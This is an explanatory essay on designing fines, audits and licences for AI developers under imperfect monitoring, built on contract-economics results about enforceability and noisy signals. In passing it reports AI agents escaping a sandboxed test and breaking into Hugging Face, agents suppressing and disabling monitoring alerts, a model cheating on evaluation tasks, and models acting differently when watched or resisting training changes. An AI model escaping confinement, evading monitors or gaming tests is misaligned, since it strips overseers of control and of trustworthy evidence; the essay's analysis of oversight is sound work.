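# Designing incentives and audits for AI developers when monitoring is imperfect and high-dimensional

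## Who is being rewarded, and what can be observed

In economics, a principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, depends on the conduct of another, the agent, and cannot observe it directly. The principal sets the agent's rewards or penalties. Insurers and policyholders have this relationship, as do patients and doctors, and governments and the companies that train advanced AI models. The government wants a company to test its models properly, guard them against theft and hold back a release that looks dangerous. These measures take money and time, and outsiders see only indirect evidence of whether the company carried them out, such as a published test score or an incident report.

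A principal can tie fines, payments or licences to the observable traces of a developer's work, and it can order an audit to get better ones. Whether this makes careful behaviour worthwhile for the developer depends on how closely the traces reflect what the developer did.

Most of the theory comes from contract economics. Bengt Holmström set out its core in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), which concerns people whose private actions change the probability distribution of an outcome. He restated the model in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). An agent chooses a level of effort *e* that the principal cannot see. The principal sees a result *x* = *e* + *ε*, where *ε* is everything the agent does not control, such as market conditions or measurement error, so a bad result does not prove low effort. Holmström credits James Mirrlees with a more convenient formulation,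 in which the agent chooses a probability distribution over results. A careful developer's test scores and incident counts come from a different distribution than a careless developer's, and the principal sees one draw.

The signal is everything the principal observes that depends, with noise, on what the agent did. A measure is one component of the signal, such as a single benchmark score.

### Hidden action and hidden knowledge

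Economists call hidden conduct moral hazard. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) defines it as arising when an action is costly to the agent and others observe it imperfectly. For example, a developer might promise a round of safety tests and run only half of them. Hidden knowledge, or adverse selection, concerns facts about the agent that exist before the dealing starts, as when a developer knows that its model readily helps with malware and applies for a licence without disclosing this.

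To address hidden action, the principal needs a reward rule under which the careful choice earns the developer the most. To address hidden knowledge, it needs terms that lead developers with bad models to stay out voluntarily. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models such terms. The regulator charges every provider a fee to enter the market and offers licences whose value depends on test evidence. A provider that knows its model breaks the rules expects to earn back no more than the fee, so it does not enter. A provider with a compliant model expects a profit. The scheme does not physically stop anyone from entering, so it relies on providers to work out their own odds and act on them.

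The two problems reinforce each other. A developer that skipped its tests last year knows something about its model this year that nobody else does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could harm the market. Responsible developers pay for safety work while less cautious ones spend less and make similar claims, and a buyer who cannot tell them apart has no reason to pay the responsible ones more.

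### Three relationships

The most obvious relationship is between the regulator and the developer. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is an early attempt to organise it by law. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the companies hold much of the expertise, so they design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The relationship has already led to a lawsuit. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its testing (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that every major laboratory has faced the same challenge.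 No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The principal can be a customer as well as a regulator. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) treats the buyer of an AI service as the principal and the provider as the agent, whose actions the buyer cannot observe. For example, the buyer may not know whether the provider is using the model it advertised.

When a developer trains a model, the developer becomes the principal, the model is the agent, and the reward is a numerical score that training uses to adjust the model. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that training can change the model's objective in response to what the model did, whereas in ordinary contract theory an employer pays a worker whose preferences stay fixed. A model that is aware of its training may therefore act to avoid the change.

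The remaining pair is the public and the auditor. Readers of an audit report cannot tell how hard the auditor looked, and the auditor's own interests may pull it towards going easy. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator (an outside assessor working inside a developer, with access to its systems and staff) was the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. It says it takes no other payment from them.

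OpenAI is thus an agent in relation to California and a principal in relation to its own models. A fine on the company changes a model's behavior only if the company responds by changing how it trains or confines that model.

Sometimes several agents produce one outcome together, as when a firm builds a product on a developer's model. Suppose a precaution costs 6 million and prevents a loss of 10 million that the two would split equally. Either one acting alone would spend 6 million to save itself 5 million, so neither takes the precaution. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* traces the analysis of this underprovision to Holmström's work on teams. Fixing it generally takes monitoring, penalties or a party that bears the whole residual gain or loss.

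### What an outsider can see

Brundage and colleagues list 37 kinds of information an auditor might use, from access to the model itself to casual conversations with staff.

| Evidence | What it records | Who usually holds the original |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | How a model does on a fixed set of questions or tasks | The developer, or an outside tester |
| Red-team results | What testers obtained when they tried to provoke harmful behaviour | The developer, or an outside tester |
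| Transcripts and reasoning traces | What the model wrote and did during a task, step by step | The developer |
| Model internals | The numerical weights, and the activity inside the model as it runs | The developer |
| Spending and compute records | Money and computing time, declared and logged | The developer |
| Governance records and interviews | Board minutes, approval emails, staff accounts | The developer and its staff |
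| Incidents | Escapes, misuse, complaints, breaches | The developer, users and victims |

Evaluators already combine several of these. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating on tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) also lists OpenAI's own answers to an "assurance checklist" among the reasons for confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. In November 2026 OpenAI went further and signed agreements with four embedded assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things.

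Such a signal is high-dimensional, meaning that it has many components. If each of the 37 entries were only a yes or a no, there would be about 137 billion possible signals, and a single transcript can run to thousands of words. A regulator will never see most of these signals, and it cannot write down a fine for each one or estimate how likely each would be if the developer had been careful.

Under Holmström's informativeness principle, an extra signal is valuable if and only if it carries further information about what the agent did. In principle, then, a principal who knew how likely each measurement was under each action could only gain from more measures. Real principals know few of these probabilities, so they reduce the evidence to a few scores and thresholds, and the agent can learn which ones count.

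### Noise, omission and alteration

Test results are noisy. As Singh and colleagues describe, a regulator tests a model on a finite sample, and a model that fails on one sample may pass on another. More testing shrinks this error, but it does less to address the risk that a result may not carry over from the test to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from evaluations about behavior outside the settings tested. He also thought the findings could be very meaningful, and cited strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some distant goal.

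Omission is harder to repair because more of the same evidence does not fill the gap. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, received four, and narrowed its assessment. According to a voluntary industry standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that none of the embedded assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees at all, as reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

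Evidence also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system.

Alteration means the agent can change a signal without changing the conduct it is meant to reflect. Holmström encountered this problem before he became an economist. At 23, he was collecting data for a planning model of the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom, which had thousands of variables covering 20 to 30 factories. Managers knew headquarters would use the model to allocate investment, and they wanted to know which numbers would get their factory enough money. Holmström recommended abandoning the project.

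AI developers have the same power in milder and stronger forms. Under Apollo's terms, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines, which limits the damage. Models can also interfere with monitoring. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

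Developers have especially strong influence over incident counts. The complaint's figure of more than 80 losses of control during testing comes from OpenAI's own reports to the attorney general, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If penalties rise with such a count, the developer that searches its logs most thoroughly is penalized most. The Decoder reported that METR has urged companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, which would reduce the developer's control over the count.

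### The smallest fine that works

Suppose a developer can run a safety programme or skip it, and skipping saves 10 million dollars. The regulator cannot see the choice. It orders an audit, which produces an adverse finding with probability 0.6 if the developer skipped the programme and 0.1 if it did not. An adverse finding brings a fine *F*. In millions, the developer's expected costs are:

- running the programme: 10 + 0.1*F*
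- skipping it: 0.6*F*

The developer runs the programme if 10 + 0.1*F* ≤ 0.6*F*, or (0.6 − 0.1) × *F* ≥ 10, so the fine must be at least 20 million. In general, the difference between the two probabilities, multiplied by the fine, must be at least as large as what the agent saves by deviating from the conduct the principal wants. Holmström's model has the same requirement, called incentive compatibility, which is that the agent must expect to do at least as well from the action the principal wants as from any other.

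A fine equal to the saving from skipping the programme is too small when audits are imperfect. With a fine of 10 million, skipping costs 6 million on average and running the programme costs 11 million. That fine would be enough only if the audit caught every skipper and never accused anyone else. With the audit in the example, the necessary fine doubles to 20 million, and careful developers sometimes have to pay it too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models the AI supply chain, finds that audits and fines raise safety investment without public money, though they reduce profits and may slow adoption, but it assumes perfect enforcement.

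That payment averages 2 million and comes from false alarms, which are adverse findings against a developer that did what was wanted. The regulator could return it by cutting every developer's licence fee by 2 million. This would not change incentives, because a developer gets the discount whatever it does. A company that cares only about averages would need no further compensation. A company that dislikes risk would want extra compensation for the chance of losing 20 million through bad luck, and one that found the whole burden too heavy would leave the market.

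If the fine works, every developer runs the programme, so the regulator knows that every adverse finding is a false alarm. Holmström notes the same oddity in his model, where the principal can predict the agent's choice and so learns nothing about it from the result, but must still pay by the result. If the regulator waived fines because the accused were surely innocent, developers would soon stop running the programme. The regulator must therefore be able to commit to a rule in advance and keep to it afterwards.

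More noise in the signal narrows the gap between the two probabilities. If the audit caught only 30% of skippers, the fine would have to be 50 million, and careful developers would pay 5 million on average. Omission can close the gap. If nothing the auditor is allowed to see shows whether a developer skipped the programme, both probabilities are 0.1 and no fine is large enough to deter skipping.

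The developer can also alter its records. Suppose that spending 3 million on this cuts the risk of an adverse finding from 0.6 to 0.2 for a developer that skips the programme. Skipping the programme and altering the records then costs 3 + 0.2*F million, where F is the fine in millions. At a fine of 20 million, that is 7 million, against 12 million for running the programme, so the developer skips it. The fine must exceed 70 million before running the programme is cheaper, and the developer may not be able to pay that much. Raising the fine also encourages alteration, which lowers the expected cost of skipping once the fine exceeds 7.5 million.

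### Why AI is harder than pollution or accounting

Regulators of factories and company accounts face the same problems, but the problems are worse for AI, partly because the harms that matter most are rare. An inspector can measure what leaves a chimney every day, but a regulator cannot wait for catastrophes and count them. Suppose, for illustration, that skipping the programme raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A fine that applied only after a disaster would have to be 10 million divided by 0.0009, or about 11 billion dollars, and a developer that could not pay it would not be fully deterred by it. Lesser incidents are much more common, as the 80 reports show, so they are a more usable signal, provided that the care that prevents small escapes also prevents large ones.

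A real developer also has more options than the two in the example. It can run the programme on an earlier version of the model, narrow the programme's scope, schedule it too late to affect the release, or do something no regulator has thought of. The AI model can take actions of its own. UK AISI's agenda cites a 2015 result by Carroll that simple linear rewards are optimal when the principal does not know what the agent can do. The result assumes that no available action could harm the principal severely, which AISI does not want to assume about AI.

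Methods for evaluating AI are new. Brundage and colleagues contrast AI with food safety, which rests on more than a century of research. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko (2026) describes AI systems that are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this because the company fitted them with software that recognised emissions tests. Engineers wrote that software, and investigators could look for it, but a model may learn to do the same in training without anyone intending it. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching. The 0.6 in the example would then depend partly on what the model has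 learned about audits, and the regulator could not work it out from past audits of other models.

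## When a safety rule can be enforced at all

If a developer can only run its safety programme or skip it, a large enough fine deters skipping, provided that the audit can tell the two apart at all. When the developer has a third option, there may be no fine or reward based on the available evidence, however large, that makes careful work its best choice.

An action is enforceable (economists also say "implementable") if some reward rule based on the signal makes it the agent's best choice. An exact condition determines when such a rule exists, and a small example illustrates most of it.

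### A test that no reward can fix

Suppose a developer can prepare a model for release in three ways. One is polishing, which means training the model on material that resembles the safety test. This raises the model's score without making it safer.

| Action | Cost (millions) | Chance of passing the test | Chance of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 10 | 70% | 5% |
| Skimping | 2 | 40% | 20% |
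| Polishing for the test | 5 | 90% | 20% |

At first the regulator sees only whether the model passes, and it pays a reward *w* for a pass. Careful work pays the developer at least as much as skimping if 0.7*w* − 10 ≥ 0.4*w* − 2, so *w* must be at least 26.7 million. Careful work pays at least as much as polishing if 0.7*w* − 10 ≥ 0.9*w* − 5, so *w* must be a fine of at least 25 million for passing. No value of *w* meets both conditions.

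Suppose the developer polishes with probability 0.6 and skimps with probability 0.4. It passes 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70% of the time, as often as a careful developer, at an average cost of 3.8 million. Whatever the regulator pays for a pass or charges for a failure, the developer on average receives the same payment as for careful work and spends 6.2 million less. It doesn't need to randomize, because if the mixture is more profitable than careful work, then polishing or skimping alone must be too.

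### The general condition

When payments can be as large as necessary in either direction, an action is enforceable if and only if no mixture of the agent's other actions gives every signal the same probability as that action does, at a lower average cost. The theorem comes from Hermalin and Katz (1991), *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*, and this statement of it follows Sekiguchi (2001), *On the Implementability Condition in Agency Models*.

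The example shows why such a mixture rules out enforcement. The converse is more surprising, and it follows from linear algebra. Write *t*(*y*) for the payment after signal *y*, π(*y*|*a*) for the probability of that signal under action *a*, and *c*(*a*) for the action's cost. To enforce the careful action *a\**, the payments must satisfy, for every other action *a*,

Σ *t*(*y*) [π(*y*|*a\**) − π(*y*|*a*)] ≥ *c*(*a\**) − *c*(*a*), summing over all signals *y*.

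This is a list of linear inequalities in the payments, one for each deviation. It has no solution only if the inequalities can be multiplied by non-negative weights and added up so that the payments cancel on the left and a positive number remains on the right. Scaled to sum to one, the weights are the probabilities of a mixture of deviations that produces the same distribution of signals as following the rule, and the number on the right is what the developer saves by using that mixture instead.

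In the example, the two inequalities are 0.3*w* ≥ 8 for skimping and −0.2*w* ≥ 5 for polishing. Multiplying them by 0.4 and 0.6 and adding gives 0 ≥ 6.2, so no value of *w* satisfies both. By linear duality, there is always either a working reward rule or a set of weights that produces such a contradiction, but never both.

Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012), derives the same result from a game. The principal picks a payment rule, and an opponent picks a deviation and collects whatever the agent would gain from it. Careful work is enforceable exactly when the opponent can win nothing. The order of moves does not matter in such a game, so the principal can be allowed to see the deviation before choosing the rule. Careful work is therefore enforceable if each deviation, including each mixture of deviations, has some rule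 that deters it, even if the rules differ. In the example, a reward of 27 million for passing deters skimping alone and a fine of 25 million for passing deters polishing alone, but no payment rule deters the 60–40 mixture.

A regulator rarely knows a developer's costs, but according to Rahman, it can enforce the desired conduct whatever they are if every deviation changes the distribution of the signal. Sekiguchi gives a quicker test. An action is enforceable if some signal is either more likely under it than under every other action, or less likely than under every other action. A pass doesn't meet this condition, because a careful developer passes with probability 70%, which is between the 40% and 90% for the other actions.

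Ordinary businesses run into this problem less often than safety regulators do. An owner who pays a salesperson by sales, and cares only about sales, would be happy with any mixture of behaviour that was easier for the salesperson and produced the same sales. Sekiguchi proves a version of this for a risk-neutral agent. When the principal's benefit depends only on the signal, the action that creates the most value is always enforceable. A safety regulator wants fewer people harmed, and the harm can change while a test result stays the same.

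Direct observation can help even when it cannot be used as evidence in court. Suppose inspectors watch the developer work but cannot prove what they saw, so the fine must still depend on tests and incidents. A careful developer then risks being fined through bad luck. In Hermalin and Katz's model, the parties renegotiate after the inspection, when the regulator can replace the uncertain fine with a fixed sum. According to Sekiguchi, an action that was already enforceable then costs no more to bring about than if the contract could specify the action itself. If the developer makes the offer, the best action becomes enforceable even where the copying condition fails, because what the regulator will accept depends on what it saw.

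### When another measure helps

The regulator can also count serious incidents. Polishing and skimping each lead to an incident 20% of the time, so any mixture of them does too. Careful work leads to one 5% of the time, so no mixture can match its incident rate. With a fine *F* per incident and no reward for passing, careful work is at least as profitable as skimping if 0.15*F* ≥ 8 and as polishing if 0.15*F* ≥ 5. A fine of about 53 million is enough, if the developer can pay it.

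The compromised test is still somewhat useful. With a reward of 6 million for passing, the two conditions become 1.8 + 0.15*F* ≥ 8 and −1.2 + 0.15*F* ≥ 5, and a fine of about 41 million satisfies both. A larger reward makes polishing more attractive and so raises the required fine again, to about 47 million for a reward of 10 million. No reward for passing can bring the fine below about 41 million, because adding the inequalities with the old weights of 0.4 and 0.6 cancels the reward and leaves 0.15*F* ≥ 6.2.

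*Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) similarly treats information as what determines which rewards the principal can create for the agent and at what cost. Whether an extra measure makes careful work enforceable depends on whether it distinguishes careful work from every mix of behaviors that would cost the developer less and produce the same results on the existing measures.

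Sometimes a longer version of the same test does this. Suppose the test has 100 questions and the pass rates in the table apply to each question. Careful models score around 70, polished ones around 90 and neglected ones around 40. The regulator could reward scores between 60 and 80, which developers would almost never get if they polished or neglected the whole model.

But the developer could polish 60% of the subjects on the test and neglect the rest. If the regulator draws its questions at random across subjects, each question has a 70% chance of being answered correctly, and the total score has the same distribution as a careful developer's. If costs scale with the number of subjects, the bill is again 3.8 million. The regulator can respond by comparing scores across subjects, but the developer can then polish only some kinds of question within each subject.

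Developers can game incident counts too. Suppose the developer has a fourth option: skip the safety work but keep the model's riskiest features switched off until the regulator has finished counting incidents. This costs 8 million, mostly in lost sales. The cut-down model passes the test 70% of the time and causes no incidents during the count. Any rule that rewards passes and fines incidents therefore pays the developer at least as much for this option as for careful work, which costs 2 million more.

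A perverse rule that penalised a clean record could discourage the fourth option, but it would not make careful work enforceable. A developer that chose the fourth option with probability 0.75, polished with probability 0.15 and skimped with probability 0.10 would match careful work's 70% pass rate and 5% incident rate, at a cost of 6.95 million. If incidents and test results are independent under each action, this mixture also produces each combination of test result and incident as often as careful work does. Careful work is therefore unenforceable again until the regulator counts incidents after the features are turned on.

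Each action can be drawn as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the signals. Mixtures of deviations fill in the region between their points, called the convex hull, and careful work is enforceable if its point lies outside that region. Mixtures of polishing and skimping form only a line segment. Adding the fourth option turns the segment into a triangle with careful work inside it.

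New measures add dimensions, which makes it harder for a few deviations to surround the point that represents careful behavior, while new deviations make it easier by adding corners to the shape they form. A regulator with dozens of independent records is well placed against a developer with a handful of options, but much worse placed against one with thousands. It loses its advantage if it combines the records into a single grade, because its rewards can then depend only on that grade.

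Secrecy can also make a rule enforceable. In one of Rahman's examples, an agent can copy the desired action by mixing two others, but the right mixture depends on what a second person is doing. If the agent's pay depends on the second person's instructions, and those are kept secret from the agent, it cannot choose the right mixture.

Similarly, a regulator could choose between two versions of a test by a secret coin toss. Suppose polishing yields a 90% pass rate on version A and 80% on version B, while the other rates stay as they were. The mixture that copies careful work's pass rate then needs 60% polishing for A and 75% for B. Careful work is enforceable because no single mixture works for both. But the developer would have to receive about 207 million for passing B and pay a fine of about 153 million for passing A. Nobody would adopt this rule, even though careful work is enforceable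 in Hermalin and Katz's sense, which guarantees only that a suitable payment rule exists.

### Several agents and one signal

Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin introduced two related conditions in 1994. They were studying people who deal with each other repeatedly, see only a noisy public signal of what the others did, and reward and punish each other through future cooperation.

Individual full rank holds for a player if, with everyone else's behaviour fixed, the player's actions produce linearly independent distributions of the signal. This means that none of the distributions is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. Every action of that player is then enforceable whatever the costs, which is more than a regulator needs if it wants only one particular action.

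Individual full rank requires the signal to have at least as many possible values as the player has actions. A pass-or-fail test has only two values, and the developer originally has three actions, so the condition fails. Tests and incidents together have four values, and the condition holds for the original three actions. It fails when the fourth option is added, because the signal probabilities under careful work are then a weighted sum of those under the other actions.

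Pairwise full rank is a condition on two players that makes it possible to tell which of them deviated. Each player has a list of signal distributions, one for each action that player could take while the other behaves as intended. The two lists share the distribution produced when both behave as intended. With that duplicate removed, all the distributions must be linearly independent. If the players have *m* and *n* actions, that makes *m* + *n* − 1 distributions.

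*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where monitoring can't identify who broke an agreement. Two firms agree to restrict output and can observe only whether the market price is high. The chance of a high price is 90% if both keep the agreement, 80% if one cheats, and 10% if both do. A low price is evidence of cheating, but it doesn't show which firm cheated, so punishment has to destroy value the firms would have shared instead of moving it from the guilty firm to the innocent one. The firms are also sometimes punished when neither cheated, because the price is low 10% of the time even if both keep the agreement.

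The same difficulty arises between an AI developer and a company that builds a product on its model. Suppose each can save 1 million by neglecting its own precautions, and neglect by either raises the chance of an incident from 10% to 20%. If a regulator learns only whether an incident happened, it must fine each firm at least 10 million per incident to deter neglect. Even when both firms are careful, they then pay an average of 2 million in total fines.

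Now suppose that logs show whether a failure began in the model or in the product. Each kind happens 5% of the time when both firms are careful, and a firm's neglect raises the rate of failures that begin on its side to 15%. The firm where the failure began can pay the other 10 million. Neglect then costs each firm as much as before, and two careful firms break even on average. With two actions each, the firms need three independent distributions. Splitting incidents into two kinds provides them, which is a good reason to keep records that can attribute a failure.

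Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved that if the signal is rich enough in this sense, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could impose. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, apply this result to companies that have agreed to tell one another about security breaches. In a simple version of their model, each company that discloses gives every other company a benefit *G* and bears a loss *L*, for instance in reputation. If the companies interact only once, none discloses, even when (*N* − 1)*G* exceeds *L* and all *N* companies would gain from full disclosure. If they interact repeatedly and are patient, a public rating of each company's honesty can sustain disclosure, even if the rating is error-prone, because a company with a bad rating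 can lose the others' cooperation later.

The ratings must be specific enough to reveal one company's conduct. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) studies signals that barely change when any single player changes its action. Such a change is technically detectable, but for a given degree of patience, repeated interaction then supports little beyond what the players would do in a single round. A total count of AI incidents across an industry of several hundred developers would be such a signal.

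### Keeping non-compliant models out

So far, the developer has been choosing how careful to be. Singh and colleagues instead designed their entry fees and licences for providers whose models are already finished, some compliant and some not. The fee is *C*, and a licence is worth between zero and a cap *R*.

Each model has an evidence distribution, which gives the probability of each possible test result. A menu of licences can deter every non-compliant provider while keeping every compliant one if and only if the non-compliant evidence distributions form a closed, convex set. Convex means that any mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so a model exactly at the limit counts as non-compliant.

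A provider can produce a mixture by sending each customer query at random to one of two models. Suppose the mixture satisfies the rule, neither model does on its own, and the fee is 15. To attract the mixing provider, the regulator must offer a licence with an expected value above 15, say 16. That value is an average of the licence's values with each model alone, so the licence must be worth at least 16 with one of them. A provider with only that non-compliant model would therefore enter too.

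For the converse, suppose the set is closed and convex and a compliant model lies outside it. By a standard theorem (Hahn–Banach), some scoring function gives the compliant model a higher expected score than every model in the set. The regulator can shift and shrink this score until it fits between zero and *R* and the best non-compliant model's expected score is exactly *C*. The compliant model's expected score is then slightly above *C*. This works for any cap *R* above the fee *C*, but the profit may be tiny, and any entry cost the regulator has overlooked could wipe it out.

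Checklists usually fail the condition. Suppose a model must refuse more than 70% of dangerous requests about cyberattacks and more than 70% of those about biological weapons. Model A refuses 95% of the cyberattack requests and 55% of the biological weapons requests, and model B does the reverse, so neither complies. But a service that splits its queries evenly between them refuses 75% of each kind, so it meets both criteria.

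The models that fail a given criterion form a convex set. A provider fails the checklist if it fails any item, so the failing models form a union of these sets, which is usually not convex. If a provider can instead pass by meeting any one of several criteria, the failing models are those that fail every criterion, and this intersection of convex sets is convex.

Singh and colleagues regard mixing as a way to get round the rules without improving the models. The mixed service does refuse 75% of requests, as the rule requires, but this average overstates the protection if users can repeat their requests. Someone with a dangerous question about biology can keep asking until model A answers.

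A regulator that wants to be sure of deterring every non-compliant provider can also treat all mixtures of non-compliant models as non-compliant, which means regulating the convex hull. This excludes some providers that obey the original rule. In the example, mixtures of failing models can reach any pair of refusal rates that add up to 170% or less, so the two 70% requirements become a single requirement that the rates average more than 85%. An honest provider whose model refused 80% of both kinds of request would be excluded.

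Another remedy is to write a rule that is convex from the start, such as one on weighted average accuracy across groups of cases instead of accuracy on the worst group. With such a rule, the regulator gives up part of what it wanted to protect.

### Licences as bets

The simplest licence pays *R* if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. If applying costs a fee *C*, a non-compliant provider stays out as long as its chance of passing by luck is no higher than *C*/*R*. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues use a fee of 15 and cap *R* at 250, which gives a threshold of 6%. The conventional 5% error rate is not enough by itself to keep non-compliant providers out. If a licence is worth more than twenty times the fee, they gain on average by applying, even though nineteen in twenty of them fail and lose the fee.

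A licence's value can also build up over many test cases, starting at the fee. After each case, the regulator multiplies the value by 1 + λ(*h* − τ) and caps the final value at *R*. Here *h* is the score on that case, τ is the average score that a model must exceed, and λ is a stake that the provider chooses before seeing the result.

Suppose *h* is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and τ is 0.7. With a stake of 1, a safe response multiplies the value by 1.3 and an unsafe one by 0.3. If a model responds safely exactly 70% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1, and the expected final value cannot exceed the fee, whatever the stakes. If it responds safely in 18 of 20 cases, a stake of 1 each time turns a fee of 15 into about 150.

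The burden of proof falls on the provider, which must know its model well enough to bet sensibly. A provider whose model is safe 75% of the time is compliant, but with a stake of 1 it would typically lose nearly everything. With a stake of 0.2, its licence typically grows by about 0.6% per case, so it needs hundreds of cases to earn much. Singh and colleagues prove that every compliant provider can expect a profit once there are enough cases, but the number required grows as the model gets closer to the limit.

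Three experiments tested the theory. In a simulation, a regulator prohibited three evidence distributions and checked providers against each one separately. A provider that mixed the three in equal parts obtained a valuable licence, because the mixture did not resemble any of them closely enough to fail a check. When the regulator also prohibited all mixtures of the three, the provider chose not to participate.

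Another experiment used Waterbirds, an image dataset in which most waterbirds in the training data appear against water, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. The compliant model had gone through training designed to prevent this, and the non-compliant one had not. After 300 images to calibrate the test, the compliant model's licence grew to the cap of 250, while the other never recovered its fee of 15. The regulator's task was easy because it defined the prohibited set using the non-compliant model itself, whereas real regulators would have to describe bad models they had never seen.

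The remaining experiment simulated a fairness rule that required the rates of positive predictions for two groups to differ by less than 0.6. The licence relied on a substitute measure that tends to overstate the gap. For a true gap of 0.5, the measure averages about 0.58 if the two groups' results are independent, which leaves hardly any margin to bet on. Compliant providers with a gap of 0.5 stayed out, and providers joined only when the gap was down to 0.45.

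This assumes that providers know their own evidence distribution and enter only when they expect to profit. A developer that overestimates its model will enter and lose money, but only after the model is on the market. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that providers may be risk-averse, imperfectly rational or colluding, and that the cost of proving compliance may favour large incumbents. The licence must also capture everything a provider gains from being in the market. A company that wanted market share or data more than this year's revenue might enter even if it expected to lose money.

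The guarantee also requires the test results to be representative samples of how the model behaves for customers. If the model responds more safely to the regulator's test cases than to customers, a non-compliant provider can bet on the safer test results and win.

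## How strong an incentive noisy evidence can support

An enforceable rule can still be impractical. The rule based on a secret coin toss needed payments of more than 150 million dollars in each direction to deter deviations that saved the developer at most 8 million. They had to be that large because a mix of polishing and skimping produced almost the same results as careful work. One statistical measure of how far apart two distributions are gives the exact maximum incentive that a given amount of risk can provide.

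### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio of a signal is its probability if the agent deviates, divided by its probability if the agent does what the principal wants. In the example of the skipped safety programme, an adverse finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.1, or 6, and a clean report has one of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. A fine attached to a signal with a ratio of 1 costs careful and careless developers the same on average, so it gives neither a reason to change.

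Under Holmström's informativeness principle, an extra measure is valuable if and only if it changes some of the likelihood ratios. If a second office merely copies the auditor's conclusion, two adverse findings have the same ratio of 6 as one, so the copy is worthless. If a second auditor works independently and is equally accurate, two adverse findings have a ratio of 36, one adverse finding and one clean report have a ratio of 2.7, and two clean reports have a ratio of 0.2. A measure can help even when the developer has no influence over it. If every other company's model failed the same test in the same week, the test was probably faulty, so a failure is weaker evidence against the developer.

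Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, ask how a principal should condense data that are too rich to use in full. In their example, call-centre software turns recorded conversations into ratings such as "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory", and finer ratings cost more to produce. With one employee and two levels of effort, the best ratings depend only on the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely a conversation is under each level of effort. The employer ranks all possible conversations by this ratio and divides the ranking into a few ratings. A regulator could grade a developer's transcripts this way, but it would have to know how often careful and careless developers produce each kind of transcript. Li and Yang assume the employer has the equivalent knowledge about its employee.

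### The ceiling

Write *p*(*y*) for the probability of signal *y* if the developer is careful, *q*(*y*) for its probability under some deviation, and *t*(*y*) for the reward, with fines as negative rewards. By deviating, the developer loses on average

Σ *t*(*y*) [*p*(*y*) − *q*(*y*)] = Σ *p*(*y*) *d*(*y*) *t*(*y*), where *d*(*y*) = 1 − *q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*).

So *d* is one minus the likelihood ratio. Its average for a careful developer is zero, because the probabilities in *p* and in *q* both add up to one. The sum on the right is therefore the covariance between *d* and the reward, and a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The variance of *d* has a name, the chi-squared divergence:

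χ² = Σ [*p*(*y*) − *q*(*y*)]² / *p*(*y*).

This gives the ceiling:

reward lost by deviating ≤ standard deviation of the reward × √χ².

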